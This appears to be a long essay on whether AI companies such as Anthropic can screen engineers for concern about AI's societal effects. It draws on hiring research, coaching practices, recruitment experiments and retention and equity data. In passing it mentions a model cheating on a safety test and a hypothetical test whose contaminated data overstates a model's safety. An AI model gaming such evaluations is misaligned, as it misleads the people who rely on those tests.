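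80,000 Hours advised engineers to avoid certain jobs, including making the training of very large models more efficient, unless they felt "awesome" about the company as a force for good. Anthropic's advertisements for much the same kind of work list caring about societal impacts. If engineers followed this advice, the thoughtful ones would apply only if they believed in the company, so the applicants would already lean towards it before any interviews.

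A reader who disagreed with Ellen argued that the jobs concerned people refused would go to people with less skill and less interest in safety, and that the company would still make itself look almost as responsible. People's beliefs in an organisation tend to converge, the reader argued, so it helps to have somebody inside who keeps making the case for caution. A worried capabilities engineer may even do more good than a safety researcher, because colleagues expect safety researchers to worry, and because the engineer may see work that the safety team does not.

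The strongest reply to the objection is that a workforce that trusts its employer too much may still be safer than one that doesn't care about AI's effects on society. But colleagues' views can converge in either direction, and one new engineer among more than 5,000 employees is much more likely to adopt their outlook than to change it, unless she finds others who share her doubts.

### Which effects on society count

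Other critics include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher. They object that people in the AI industry interpret AI's effects on society too narrowly, as the risk of a future catastrophe, and neglect the harm that AI already does. Ellen's examples of this harm include companies copying personal and copyrighted material without consent, software that exploits gig workers, untested uses of AI in hospitals and schools, and pollution from data centres.

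An engineer who had spent years on one of these problems would clearly care about the societal impacts of her work. She might still do badly at Anthropic if Huxiu is right that candidates who talk only about product-level risks struggle in the culture interview. A well-meaning interviewer could easily mark her down by reasoning like the reader who argued with Ellen. That reader thought it important to separate ordinary AI safety from the danger of AI escaping human control, and described work on making a model less racist as only marginally helpful against that danger.

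Anthropic can fairly answer that it has a team researching societal impacts and that its job advertisements don't mention catastrophe. A company that believes its products could kill everyone also has some reason to treat that danger as the most urgent. But reading the criterion as interest in catastrophe alone would weaken one of the main arguments for it, that interested engineers notice warning signs others miss. An engineer who has read only about runaway AI may be no better than anyone else at recognising that thousands of friendly letters to pensioners are part of a fraud.

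### Telling concern from agreement

Anthropic reportedly wants candidates who think critically about the company, which is the most direct reply to the charge that it hires for agreement. Huxiu says that well-argued doubts about Anthropic greatly improve a candidate's score. But *The Washington Post* saw a text message in which an Anthropic hiring manager told an unsuccessful candidate that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", though the manager may have been joking to console the candidate. The newspaper also found that the belief that Anthropic and Amodei know what is best for the world was at the core of the company's culture. That belief could have come from hiring, from the people who chose to apply, or from years of listening to the chief executive.

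A company could test fairly cheaply whether its interviewers reward agreement. It could write two sets of answers that show the same knowledge, equally careful reasoning and the same past conduct, and give each interviewer one set at random. In one set, the candidate concludes that the company makes AI safer. In the other, she concludes that it makes AI more dangerous and wants the job to help change that. If interviewers passed the first candidate more often, they would be rewarding agreement. The answers must show equal knowledge because people who know more about AI might also be more likely to agree with the company, and an interviewer who selected only for knowledge would then seem to be selecting for agreement.

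To find out where agreement comes from, the company could ask people anonymously for their opinion of it when they apply, when they join and two years later. If agreement was much higher among those who joined than among applicants, that would suggest that the interview selected for it. A later rise could mean either that doubters had left or that colleagues had persuaded them, so the company would also need to ask people who leave. Huxiu reports that 80 per cent of Anthropic's employees stay for at least two years, but this doesn't show where agreement comes from. People may stay because they are free to argue, or because the company hired few who would want to.

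What happens to people who object is just as informative. Another reader of Kovařík's post asked how often employees openly disagree with their company's direction, how often they are satisfied with the response, and how many still work there two years later. Kovařík agreed that these questions were relevant, but he worried that critics like himself could dismiss any study that found no bias by saying that the selection is more indirect, perhaps hidden in a vague judgment about culture fit. Critics should therefore say in advance what would persuade them. A reasonable standard would be that doubters pass the interview as often as equally knowledgeable believers, and that their objections sometimes change what the company does.

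## Whether an interview can detect it

An employer that scores candidates on their interest in AI's effects needs those scores to predict something the candidates do later. Psychologists call this *predictive validity* and measure it as the correlation between a score given at hiring and a later outcome, where 0 means the score is no guide to the outcome and 1 means it is a perfect one. Almost all the research on interviews is about how well they predict job performance, and even there the correlation is well below 1.

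### What interview scores predict

An employer can compare candidates' scores with job performance only for the people it hired. Those people tend to have similar scores, so the scores look less useful among them than they would among all applicants. Researchers used to adjust for this by raising the correlations between scores and performance. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argued that they had raised them too far. Researchers had based the size of the adjustment on studies that tested applicants, but about four-fifths of the research had tested existing employees. Employers had chosen those employees by other means, so their scores still varied almost as much as applicants' scores would.

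*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists corrected average validities for selection methods. Structured interviews have a validity of 0.42, the highest of any method, down from the previous standard figure of 0.51. Unstructured interviews have a validity of 0.19, down from 0.38. Integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty and reliability, have a validity of 0.31. Situational judgement tests, which describe a problem at work and ask the candidate how to handle it, have a validity of 0.26.

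If interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, about 64 of every 100 candidates who score in the top half of a structured interview will also be in the top half for performance, compared with 56 for an unstructured interview and 50 for a coin toss. These are averages, and results differ a lot between workplaces. The validity of structured interviews mostly falls between 0.18 and 0.66. The low end of the range is 0.05 for integrity tests and just below zero for unstructured interviews.

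All these figures are for overall job performance, and researchers often don't record what managers counted when they rated it. An engineer who delivers reliable code on time could get the top rating without ever wondering who might misuse that code. So the 0.42 figure does not show that a structured interview can detect interest in AI's effects on society.

Millet, whose company sells hiring tests, cites the gap between 0.42 and 0.19 to argue that Anthropic should script its culture interview. He says that when each interviewer asks a question differently and scores it by instinct, "you've stopped measuring the candidate and started measuring the interviewer". He is right that a company can't fairly compare answers to different questions. But a script only makes the scores consistent, and interviewers could still consistently reward the wrong trait.

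### Fit with the employer

Research on how well people fit their employer comes closer to what a culture interview tries to judge. *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) combined studies that had compared people's values, goals or personalities with those of their organisations. Across 36 results covering 5,377 people, fit predicted job performance with a validity of only 0.15. The validity was 0.10 for core tasks and 0.22 for contextual performance, which includes helping colleagues and other useful things outside a job's formal duties.

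Fit was better at predicting who stayed, at 0.24. For shared values alone, the figure was 0.14 for performance and 0.38 for staying, though the figure for staying rests on five results. The overall results for both performance and staying varied so much that in some workplaces fit may predict nothing. None of the performance studies used job applicants, so the people in them were not trying to get hired when they described themselves.

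If an interview selected for agreement with the company, the people hired would tend to stay. The interview could then look successful even if the interviewers could not recognise interest in AI's effects on society.

Interviewers also misjudge fit. Cable and Judge (1997), in *Interviewers' Perceptions of Person-Organization Fit and Organizational Selection Decisions*, studied 38 recruiters who were interviewing students at an American university for real jobs. Each recruiter ranked 40 values by how well they described the organisation, and did the same for each applicant. The applicants later ranked the same values for themselves. The fit recruiters perceived correlated only weakly (0.25) with the fit calculated from the applicants' own answers.

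The recruiters' impressions still mattered a great deal. None of the 28 applicants they placed in the bottom two of five categories for fit received a job offer, compared with 48 per cent of those in the second-highest category and four of the five in the highest. Recruiters also tended to see their organisation's values in applicants they liked. The applicants may also have described themselves too favourably, but they had less reason to because the survey was confidential.

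Cable and Judge point out a difficulty with using a script to improve culture interviews. Structured interviews work partly by replacing the interviewer's general impression of fit with questions about the job, but the purpose of a culture interview is to form that impression. An earlier review, cited by Arthur and colleagues, suggested that highly structured interviews about fit might predict performance, but it covered only four studies. OPM's *Job-Fit Measures*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, describes research on using fit to reject applicants as "still in its infancy".

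### How candidates fake

In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (2007), Levashina and Campion developed a questionnaire about faking through six studies with 1,346 participants, and sorted faking into four types. Slight image creation means stretching the truth, for instance by turning one talk on biased algorithms into a long-standing interest. Extensive image creation means inventing a story or borrowing someone else's, such as a colleague's decision to report a dangerous fault. Image protection includes leaving out a launch at which the candidate kept quiet. Ingratiation includes praising interviewers and going along with their opinions.

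*Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) quotes an estimate that more than 90 per cent of undergraduate job candidates fake in some way in interviews. According to Purdue University's summary of the research behind that estimate, many exaggerate and fewer lie outright. But in a 2006 study by Weiss and Feldman, 81 per cent of people told at least one lie in a 15-minute interview. Experienced engineers may behave differently from students, since they have more real achievements to talk about.

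Interviewers can do little about faking. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reports three experiments on ways to discourage it, and found that none of the methods worked and that warning people against faking put some of them off. The paper also cites a review concluding that interviewers can hardly detect faking.

Faking would not affect how candidates rank if they all exaggerated by the same amount. Unequal exaggeration is a particular worry for an impact criterion because an engineer who has never thought about AI's effects has more to make up than one who thinks about them every week. Buehl and colleagues noted that relatively few studies had examined how much faking changes interviewers' evaluations.

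Levashina and Campion's *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview* proposes that faking depends on a candidate's capacity, willingness and opportunity. Applicants to a leading AI company probably have plenty of all three. They learn quickly, the job could make them rich, and nobody else can check how they felt about a decision four years ago. A structured interview leaves less opportunity to fake, although some features of structure may increase faking.

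One of the researchers told Purdue University that one interviewing technique may encourage faking because it shows candidates what interests the interviewer. Follow-up questions can have this effect. Pelaez advises candidates for Anthropic's culture interview to listen closely to how the interviewer frames each one, because the framing often hints at what to show next. Anthropic's repeated questions about feelings may expose a thin story, but a quick-witted candidate can also infer from them that the story needs more feeling.

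### What coaching buys

Bloomberg reported that applicants to Anthropic spend an average of $4,600 on private interview coaching, presumably counting only those who buy it. It is unclear how many do. Pelaez's firm suggests a cheaper option, three or four sessions costing about $500. According to The Decoder, some of the coaches are current OpenAI and Anthropic employees who work anonymously.

Interview coaching costs little compared with the pay a candidate can gain. Mills reports an example from Aline Lerner of interviewing.io, in which a candidate spends a few thousand dollars and earns $200,000 a year more. Before tax, $4,600 of coaching would pay for itself in the first year if it increased that candidate's chance of getting the job by 2.3 percentage points.

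In The Behavioral's *Behavioral Coaching Notes*, the coach tells people applying to Anthropic to "develop an actual moral philosophy" and suggests writing a journal by a lake. He recommends optimism to OpenAI applicants. One client planned to talk about using AI to help their child with maths and wanting to bring that to the world. The coach thought this was a good personal anecdote and improved it by adding "a broader societal context". An interviewer looking for interest in society would have heard it in the answer without knowing that the coach had added it.

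Coaches also teach candidates how to sound uncoached. *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, interviewing.io's guide, explains that rehearsed answers are clean, complete and emotionally flat, while genuine ones are messier and may start in the wrong place. It says that Anthropic's interviewers are experienced at telling the difference, which is hard to reconcile with the research on detecting lies. The guide advises readers to form real opinions instead of memorising answers, but a dishonest candidate could use its description to fake a genuine answer by hesitating and correcting herself.

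Some of this preparation may produce the trait the company wants. An engineer who spends a month reading about AI's dangers to pass an interview might find she can't stop thinking about them. But in the interview, she could sound exactly like an engineer who will forget it all within a week of getting the offer.

Anthropic forbids candidates to use AI during live interviews unless it tells them otherwise. The rule is meant to stop people from reading out a chatbot's answers, but the company encourages applicants to practise with Claude beforehand. Its sample prompts include a request for a study guide covering AI safety concepts, and the question "What does Anthropic value in candidates based on their public information?" Practising this way gives people who can't afford a coach some of the same help, but it also makes a polished answer weaker evidence of interest.

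### A worked example

If 40 of 100 candidates have the trait that the company wants, and the interview passes 70 per cent of those 40 and 40 per cent of the other 60, then 28 people with the trait pass and 24 without it. Of the 52 who pass, 54 per cent have the trait, compared with 40 per cent if the company chose at random. The interview helps, but nearly half of those who pass lack the trait, and 12 people who have it fail.

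If coaching raised the pass rate of people without the trait from 40 to 60 per cent, they would make up 36 of the 64 people who pass. The share with the trait would fall to 44 per cent, barely above the 40 per cent expected from choosing candidates at random. If coaching also raised the pass rate of people with the trait from 70 to 80 per cent, the share would still be only 47 per cent.

Real pass rates are unknown, but the task is hard. An interview that passes 70 per cent of people with the trait could pass only about 12 per cent of those without it if four-fifths of those who pass are to have the trait.

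Who applies matters as much as the interview does. If 80 of the 100 candidates had the trait, 88 per cent of those chosen by the uncoached interview would have it, compared with 80 per cent of those chosen at random. So even if most of a company's staff care about AI's effects, its interviews may have contributed very little to that.

### Methods that are harder to fake

To keep out people without the trait, a company can ask for evidence that they would find difficult or expensive to produce.

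Stated opinions are the easiest to fake. Like a candidate's stated reasons for applying, they mostly reflect how fluent she is and how much she knows about the company. The closest evidence, the weak results for unstructured interviews and for recruiters' judgments of values, is discouraging. Questions about facts are harder to fake, because someone who can explain how a model might cheat on a safety test does know it. Job knowledge tests also predict performance quite well, with a correlation of 0.40 in Sackett and colleagues' list. But a well-read engineer who doesn't care about AI's effects on society would also pass, because these questions measure only knowledge.

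Hypothetical dilemmas measure whether a candidate can work out a good, or at least acceptable, answer. Situational judgement tests have a validity of 0.26 whether they ask what people should do or what they would do. These are usually written tests with fixed answers and scoring, so the figure may overstate the validity of a dilemma that an interviewer improvises. Candidates also lose nothing by saying they would accept a hypothetical loss. Millet suggests that the applicant who admitted they would mind if Anthropic's shares fell to zero may have been the most honest person in the process.

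An account of past conduct is harder to invent because it needs names, dates and consequences that fit together. The answer reflects both what the candidate did and how well she describes it. Sackett and colleagues classify questions that begin "tell me about a time when" as samples of work behavior, and such methods tend to predict job performance better than general personality tests. Candidates can still embellish, and someone who has worked only on harmless products may have no relevant experience to describe.

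References report what other people saw, and a candidate can't fake one unless a former colleague lies for her. The questions Anthropic reportedly asks referees about ethical friction are therefore a useful check on her own account. But candidates usually choose friendly referees, and a manager she once reported to the regulator might call her difficult. Sackett and colleagues' list has no figure for references, and there seems to be no study of whether references reveal concern about a technology's effects.

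A company could also hide a safety problem in a *work sample*, an exercise that resembles the job. It might ask a candidate to speed up a program that tests an AI model, without mentioning that some of the test questions also appear in the model's training data. The model would score well on questions it had already seen, so the test would overstate its safety. Candidates would have to spot the problem to mention it, which makes this hard to fake. Work sample scores have a correlation of 0.33 with job performance, well below an older estimate of 0.54. Nobody appears to have tested whether hiding a safety problem in a work sample measures a candidate's concern about AI's effects.

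Such an exercise would have two weaknesses. First, most people try hard when somebody is watching for a short time, but the case for an impact criterion depends on what engineers do in their ordinary work when nobody is watching. Sackett and colleagues distinguish the best that people can do from what they typically do, and give the example of US Army research in which soldiers carried out tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer ticked off the steps. Second, the exercise would leak. Interviewing.io reports that Anthropic's banking exercise has circulated on Blind and YouTube, so the company would need a steady supply of new hidden problems.

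Giving up money is the most expensive sign of interest to fake, because an insincere candidate loses the money too. In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers who believe in an employer's mission accept a smaller bonus, so a company could test for interest by paying less than its rivals and seeing who joins. Anthropic does not negotiate its offers, according to Mills, but that doesn't necessarily make them low. The Decoder puts Anthropic's salaries at up to $850,000, plus shares.

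A candidate's willingness to accept lower pay depends on more than her concern for society. A graduate with rich parents can afford a low salary more easily than one with debts, and a candidate who expects the company's shares to soar may not be sacrificing anything. Besley and Ghatak's theory supports using low pay to screen candidates, but evidence that employers can detect interest in AI's effects this way is lacking.

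Combining several methods helps if the same preparation doesn't defeat them all. In the worked example without coaching, adding a second check with the same pass rates and unrelated mistakes would raise the share of passing candidates who have the trait from 54 to 67 per cent. But the two checks together would turn away about half of the candidates who have it.

### Scoring a structured version

A company testing for this trait in a structured interview would first have to decide which meaning of "care" to score. If it chose noticing harm and acting on it, an interviewer could ask every technical candidate, "Tell me about a time when you noticed that something you were working on could harm people outside your team. What did you do?" The interviewer would then ask each candidate the same three follow-up questions, about how they discovered the problem, what they gave up to pursue it, and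 who else could describe what happened.

| Score | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | No example, or only general remarks about the importance of safety |
| 2 | A real problem that somebody else noticed, with the candidate following instructions |
| 3 | A specific harm that the candidate noticed and mentioned to someone, but did not follow up |
| 4 | A specific harm that the candidate noticed, investigated and pursued until somebody responsible made a decision |
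| 5 | The same as 4, at a real cost to the candidate, with details that a referee could confirm |

Suppose an engineer at a food-delivery company noticed that her software gave couriers deadlines they could meet only by jumping red lights. She looked up the accident reports and told her manager. When he put the matter off, she wrote to the head of operations, who changed the deadlines. Two interviewers score her account of this separately before they discuss it. One gives her 5 because she missed a promotion for going over her manager's head, which a former colleague could confirm. The other gives her 4 because she seems unsure whether that was why she missed it. Her score is 4.5. If their scores had been more than a point apart, the interviewers would have checked their notes against the scale.

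The candidate's opinion of the company and views on AI catastrophe don't affect the score. A candidate who speaks movingly about runaway AI but has no example gets 1. Requiring an example would be unfair to new graduates unless the company accepted examples from university projects or voluntary work. The scale also barely measures curiosity, so a company that wanted curious engineers would need a separately scored question, perhaps about something the candidate had recently tried to find out.

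The company would still have to check whether the scores predicted anything. It could compare them with how often recruits later reported problems, and with independent reviews of how thoroughly they tested their work. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of about 200 recruits would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic has hired more than 20 times that number since the end of 2024. But a company that rejects everyone with a low score can't learn how those people would have behaved. It would have to hire some of them, or use the score only as a tie-breaker until it had the results.

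## What it does to the supply of talent

An AI company that rejects engineers for lack of interest in AI's effects on society has to fill the same jobs from a smaller pool. A reputation for hiring this way may also attract people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the loss, but the best evidence on the gain comes from experiments with health workers and online temps.

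### What a gate costs in skill

Suppose 200 engineers apply for 10 jobs and the company hires the 10 with the highest scores for skill. If the scores follow a bell curve, those 10 average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. Now suppose a requirement unrelated to skill first rules out half the applicants. The top 10 of the remaining 100 average only 1.75.

Performance falls by less than the scores do, because the scores predict it imperfectly. Structured interviews have an average predictive validity of 0.42, so a fall of 0.31 standard deviations in scores lowers expected performance by 0.42 times 0.31, or about 0.13 standard deviations. Without the gate, the average recruit would do the job better than about 81 per cent of all applicants, compared with 77 per cent with it.

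| Gate | Average score of the 10 hired | Expected loss in performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.06 | None |
| Removes half, concern unrelated to skill | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Removes half, concern and skill correlated at 0.3 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| Removes half, concern and skill correlated at −0.3 | 1.46 | 0.25 |
| Removes 90 per cent, concern unrelated to skill | 0.80 | 0.53 |

A gate that removes 90 per cent of applicants does four times as much damage as one that removes half. It leaves 20 people for 10 jobs, so the company has to hire one in two of them, and the average recruit is better than only 63 per cent of the applicants. Anthropic's pass rate is unknown, so it is hard to say which row of the table is closest to its case.

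The correlation between concern and skill matters almost as much. It might be positive if able engineers read more widely, or negative if the best programmers think about little except programming. Requiring concern also lowers the skill of hires more at a company that judges skill well, because the company turns away people it has correctly identified as excellent. If its assessments of skill had a validity of 0.6, removing half the applicants would lower the average skill of its hires by 0.18 standard deviations.

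Supporters can argue that researchers who are concerned about AI's effects on society do better work, especially if "performance" includes safety. But if concern is unrelated to skill, about 5 of the 10 people hired without the requirement would have met it anyway, so the requirement adds only 5 concerned recruits. To make up for an average loss of 0.13 standard deviations across all 10 hires, concern would have to improve the work of each of those 5 recruits by 0.26 standard deviations.

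That assumes a perfect interview. The interview in the earlier worked example, without coaching, raised the share of people with the trait only from 40 to 54 per cent. With an interview like that, concern would have to improve a person's work by about 0.9 standard deviations to make up for the loss. The company gains about that much by hiring the top 10 of 200 people instead of 10 at random.

Counting concern as part of an applicant's score lowers performance less than using it as a gate. If skill makes up 70% of the score and concern 30%, the 10 recruits average 0.81 standard deviations above the mean for concern, practically the same as with the gate that removes half the applicants. The loss in performance is 0.07 instead of 0.13, because an outstanding engineer with middling concern can still get in. But a brilliant engineer with no concern at all can also get in, which is a problem if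 the aim is to keep out anyone who would fight a costly decision to stop.

A bell curve may also understate how much a company could lose. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that few people have enough experience to build and improve the most advanced models. If nine recruits are each worth 1 to the company and the tenth is worth 20, the total is 29. If a gate has an even chance of rejecting the tenth, and the replacement is worth 1, the expected total falls by a third, to 19.5. With a 90 per cent chance of rejection, the expected loss is 59 per cent. A company could exempt such people, but they have more influence than anyone over what it builds, so exempting them would defeat much of the gate's purpose.

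### More applicants

In recruitment experiments, researchers have told some people that a job or an employer did good, then recorded who applied, what pay they wanted and how they behaved. The experiments did not test screening applicants for their interest in doing good. An AI company could get any benefit seen in these experiments by publicising its purpose, without rejecting anyone.

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), the economists Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real data-entry firm and advertised on Craigslist in 12 American cities. They emailed further details to the 1,103 people who replied, offering each either $11 or $15 an hour at random. In some of the emails, they added four sentences explaining that the firm worked for charitable causes, such as improving education for poor children, and charged those clients only what the work cost.

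At $11 an hour, 30 per cent of people applied without the extra sentences and 38 per cent with them. At $15, the figures were 41 and 49 per cent. Overall, the extra sentences increased applications by about 24 per cent, three-quarters as much as the additional $4 an hour did.

The economists then hired 170 applicants at random to describe street photographs and count things like potholes. Those who applied after reading about the charitable work took about 17 seconds less per photograph, where the average was 140 seconds, and made slightly fewer mistakes. They also worked shorter hours. Once hired, everyone saw the same mix of charitable and commercial projects, so the differences mostly reflect who applied. Hedblom and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimate that the message cut the cost of each unit of work by about a quarter.

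If a reputation for caring about society brought an AI company a quarter more applicants, equally skilled, 125 people would pass the gate that removes half. The top 10 would average 1.86, and the loss in performance would shrink from 0.13 to 0.09. The number of applicants would have to double to cancel the loss. An established AI company would probably gain less than the data-entry firm did, because its applicants already know what it stands for. The message worked equally well at both wages, which is mildly encouraging for supporters, but a difference of $4 an hour is weak evidence about jobs that can make people rich.

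### Lower pay demands

In the first of two experiments in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited people for a fictitious company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks that rarely pay more than a dollar. Telling them about the employer's social responsibility barely changed the pay that the average worker would accept. But the best performers, who normally wanted extra pay for their better work, gave up that premium after reading the message.

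The second experiment used a real start-up on Elance, a site where freelancers bid for jobs typically worth hundreds of dollars. Workers who read the message bid 44 per cent less for the same job, and the best qualified were marginally more responsive to it. If the same were true of AI engineers, skill and concern about AI's effects on society would tend to go together, and requiring that concern would exclude fewer skilled candidates than the basic calculation suggests.

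A survey in the first experiment makes that less likely, because it suggested that workers took the message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. As Burbano points out, even completely selfish people want such an employer, so the message could attract good workers without attracting concerned ones. An AI researcher can ask former colleagues what a company is like, and so has less need to guess from its good deeds than an online freelancer taking a week's work from a stranger. Accepting $100 less for a short job is also very different from giving up a million dollars a year.

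### Careers or community in Zambia

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) studied whether ambition drives out *prosocial motivation*, the wish to help others through one's work. In 2010 Zambia's government was recruiting community health assistants, a new civil-service job that mostly involved visiting households in remote areas. In half of the 48 districts, recruitment posters urged people to "boost your career" and listed better-paid jobs it could lead to, such as nursing. Posters in the other districts emphasised serving the community.

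The government received 2,457 applications, and the researchers tested and questioned the 1,585 people who came for interview. Applicants from the career districts had better exam results, averaging 24.8 points against 23.3. They scored lower for prosocial motivation, 2.34 against 2.51, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Local panels chose mainly for skill but gave some weight to prosocial motivation. The people they chose averaged 2.55 for prosocial motivation in both groups, and those from the career districts still had better exam results.

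Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that very able people could earn more by working for themselves, in farming or trade, so those who applied anyway must have cared a lot about helping others. Among weaker applicants, who had fewer alternatives, better career prospects did attract people who cared less, but the panels hired few of them.

All the recruits then trained together for a year and got the same information about careers, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied. Over the next 18 months, the career recruits made about 29 per cent more household visits than the others, who averaged 319 each. In the areas the career recruits served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25 per cent lower.

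This counts against the idea that AI companies must play down money and careers to attract people who care. It also supports choosing mainly on skill while scoring how much candidates care, roughly as the panels did. And it suggests that an advertisement can attract people with useful traits that no interviewer would find, since the best measured predictors of performance accounted for only 44 of the 101 extra visits in the unadjusted comparison.

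The part of the Zambian result that depends on able people having better-paid alternatives is the hardest to apply to AI companies. A community health assistant started on $290 a month, whereas a leading AI company pays about as well as any employer an engineer could choose. Visits are also easy to count, and the Zambian data don't cover work that is harder to count, such as an engineer's decision to investigate two odd test results.

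### Permission to cheat

A message about doing good can also make people behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) employed more than 1,500 people and found that 24 per cent more of them shirked their main duties when the employer advertised its social responsibility. If 20 in every 100 would have shirked anyway, about 25 would shirk after seeing the message. List and Momeni reported an increase of 20 per cent among more than 3,000 workers in an earlier version, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

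The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes the work as tedious tasks for an employer that said it was donating to UNICEF. The economists attribute the shirking to *moral licensing*, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to do something bad. The quality of the work did not change significantly.

Research on what people say they would do suggests the opposite. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2018) surveyed full-time American workers. Those who read about a socially responsible employer said they would be less likely to lie to it and expected to feel worse about doing so. List and Momeni's result deserves more weight because they observed what people did when they could gain by cheating.

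AI researchers risk more by cheating than anonymous temps do, because they have colleagues, reputations and valuable shares at stake. Still, moral licensing could affect anyone. An engineer who hears every week that she works for the most careful company in the industry may feel that she has done her part for safety and mark the two odd results as passes. The economists varied what they told workers and did not select them for their concern about society. Their experiment is therefore a reason for AI companies to be careful about what they tell staff after hiring them, but it isn't evidence that people who care about society cheat more.

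### Who stays and who moves

Anthropic keeps its staff unusually well. The widely repeated figure that 80 per cent of its employees stay for two years comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. It covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023 (TechRepublic, *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*). The figure was 78 per cent for Google DeepMind, 67 per cent for OpenAI and 64 per cent for Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one.

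The movement figures partly reflect the companies' sizes. If companies of 5,000 and 1,000 people each lose 2 per cent of their staff to the other, 100 people move to the smaller company and 20 to the larger, a ratio of five to one, even though staff at both are equally likely to leave. SignalFire's researchers said that some of the imbalance was to be expected because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger team of long-serving staff. DeepMind also kept almost as large a share of its recruits as Anthropic did.

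More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at 10 companies. Nolan reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At DeepMind, the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis went to Anthropic.

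Fast growth raises these ratios even when companies lose staff at the same rate. A company of 1,000 that loses 100 people and doubles in size has hired 11 people for each one who left. If it loses 100 people and grows by a tenth, it has hired only 2. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152 per cent a year since 2022 and OpenAI's by 97 per cent. If those rates held in 2025, Anthropic lost the equivalent of about 7 per cent of its starting staff that year, and OpenAI about 21 per cent. Growth therefore explains part of the difference in the ratios, but Anthropic still seems to have lost people at a much lower rate than OpenAI.

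It can't show whether screening was the reason. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about large cash offers from rivals, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Zeki's researchers thought that tighter rules on publishing research might have put people off too. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), written with an Anthropic recruiter, calls the company's mission its "strongest core differentiator" and reports that 88 per cent of candidates for technical jobs accepted its offers. But the recruiter had a reason to promote the mission, and the acceptance rate for sales and marketing jobs was even higher, at 95 per cent.

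The retention figures also include no unscreened employees for comparison. Daniela Amodei says that Anthropic has held a culture interview from the beginning, so everyone counted presumably passed one. The company could learn more by comparing people who joined in the same month, in similar jobs and with similar shares, to see whether those with higher interview scores stayed longer. Even then, a positive result might only mean that the interview had selected for agreement.

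### Shares worth millions

Money is the hardest of these explanations to separate from the mission. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion when the company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. That is an average of about $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows how the figure was calculated. The prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion more tied to stock units, which become shares when certain conditions are met. Multiplying the total by $83 gives a gross value, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives the average exercise price as $2.91, so exercising all the options would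 reduce the average stake by only about $1 million.

The $44 million average is also misleading. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees had holdings worth more than $10 million, and 600 early ones more than $100 million, so a typical employee's stake was probably closer to $10 million than to $44 million. Even $10 million makes retention figures very hard to interpret, since somebody waiting for shares worth that much has a good reason to stay whether or not she cares about society.

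Early recruits are a partial exception, since a person who joined in 2021 could hardly have counted on her employer being worth $1.5 trillion five years later. The worry is greater for those who joined as the share sale approached. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a sale, and that some feared AI would soon automate enough of their work to weaken their bargaining power.

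A mission can still sort applicants when pay is very high, because the sorting depends on the difference between offers. Suppose 100 engineers are choosing between a company with a mission and a rival without one. Half would give up as much as $500,000 a year to work for the mission, and the other half would give up nothing. If the rival pays $300,000 a year more, only the first 50 choose the company with the mission. If the company with the mission pays more, all 100 choose it, and it can't tell from their choice which of them care about the mission.

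Anthropic may have been in both positions. TechRepublic reports that Dario Amodei was unwilling to match Meta's huge salary offers, which should have put off people who cared only about salary. But an engineer who turned Meta down could have been betting on Anthropic's shares, and that bet would have made her a lot of money. She might not know herself how much the mission influenced her decision and how much the shares did.

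The public sale changes these incentives, because new recruits can no longer join before it and existing staff can begin to sell their shares. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company publishes its results for 2026. Someone with $10 million in shares could then have $4.5 million in cash before tax, if the price held, and could afford to retire or to resign over a decision she thought dangerous. If many people leave in 2027, that won't show that they never cared, but those who stay without needing the money will have given better evidence of commitment than anyone could in 2025. Some may stay for other reasons, since leading researchers also care about access to computing power and influence over what a company builds, according to Axios.

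In Zambia, the most able applicants had passed up better-paid work, so much of the selection happened when people decided whether to apply, before they met a panel. An AI company that pays as well as its rivals has to rely more on its interviews, and its candidates have more reason to fake an interest in society. In the worked example, if money attracted enough applicants without the trait to lower the share who have it from 60 to 30 per cent, the share among those who passed the interview would fall from 72 to 43 per cent, even if nobody had paid for coaching.

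## Evidence from medicine, engineering and industrial safety

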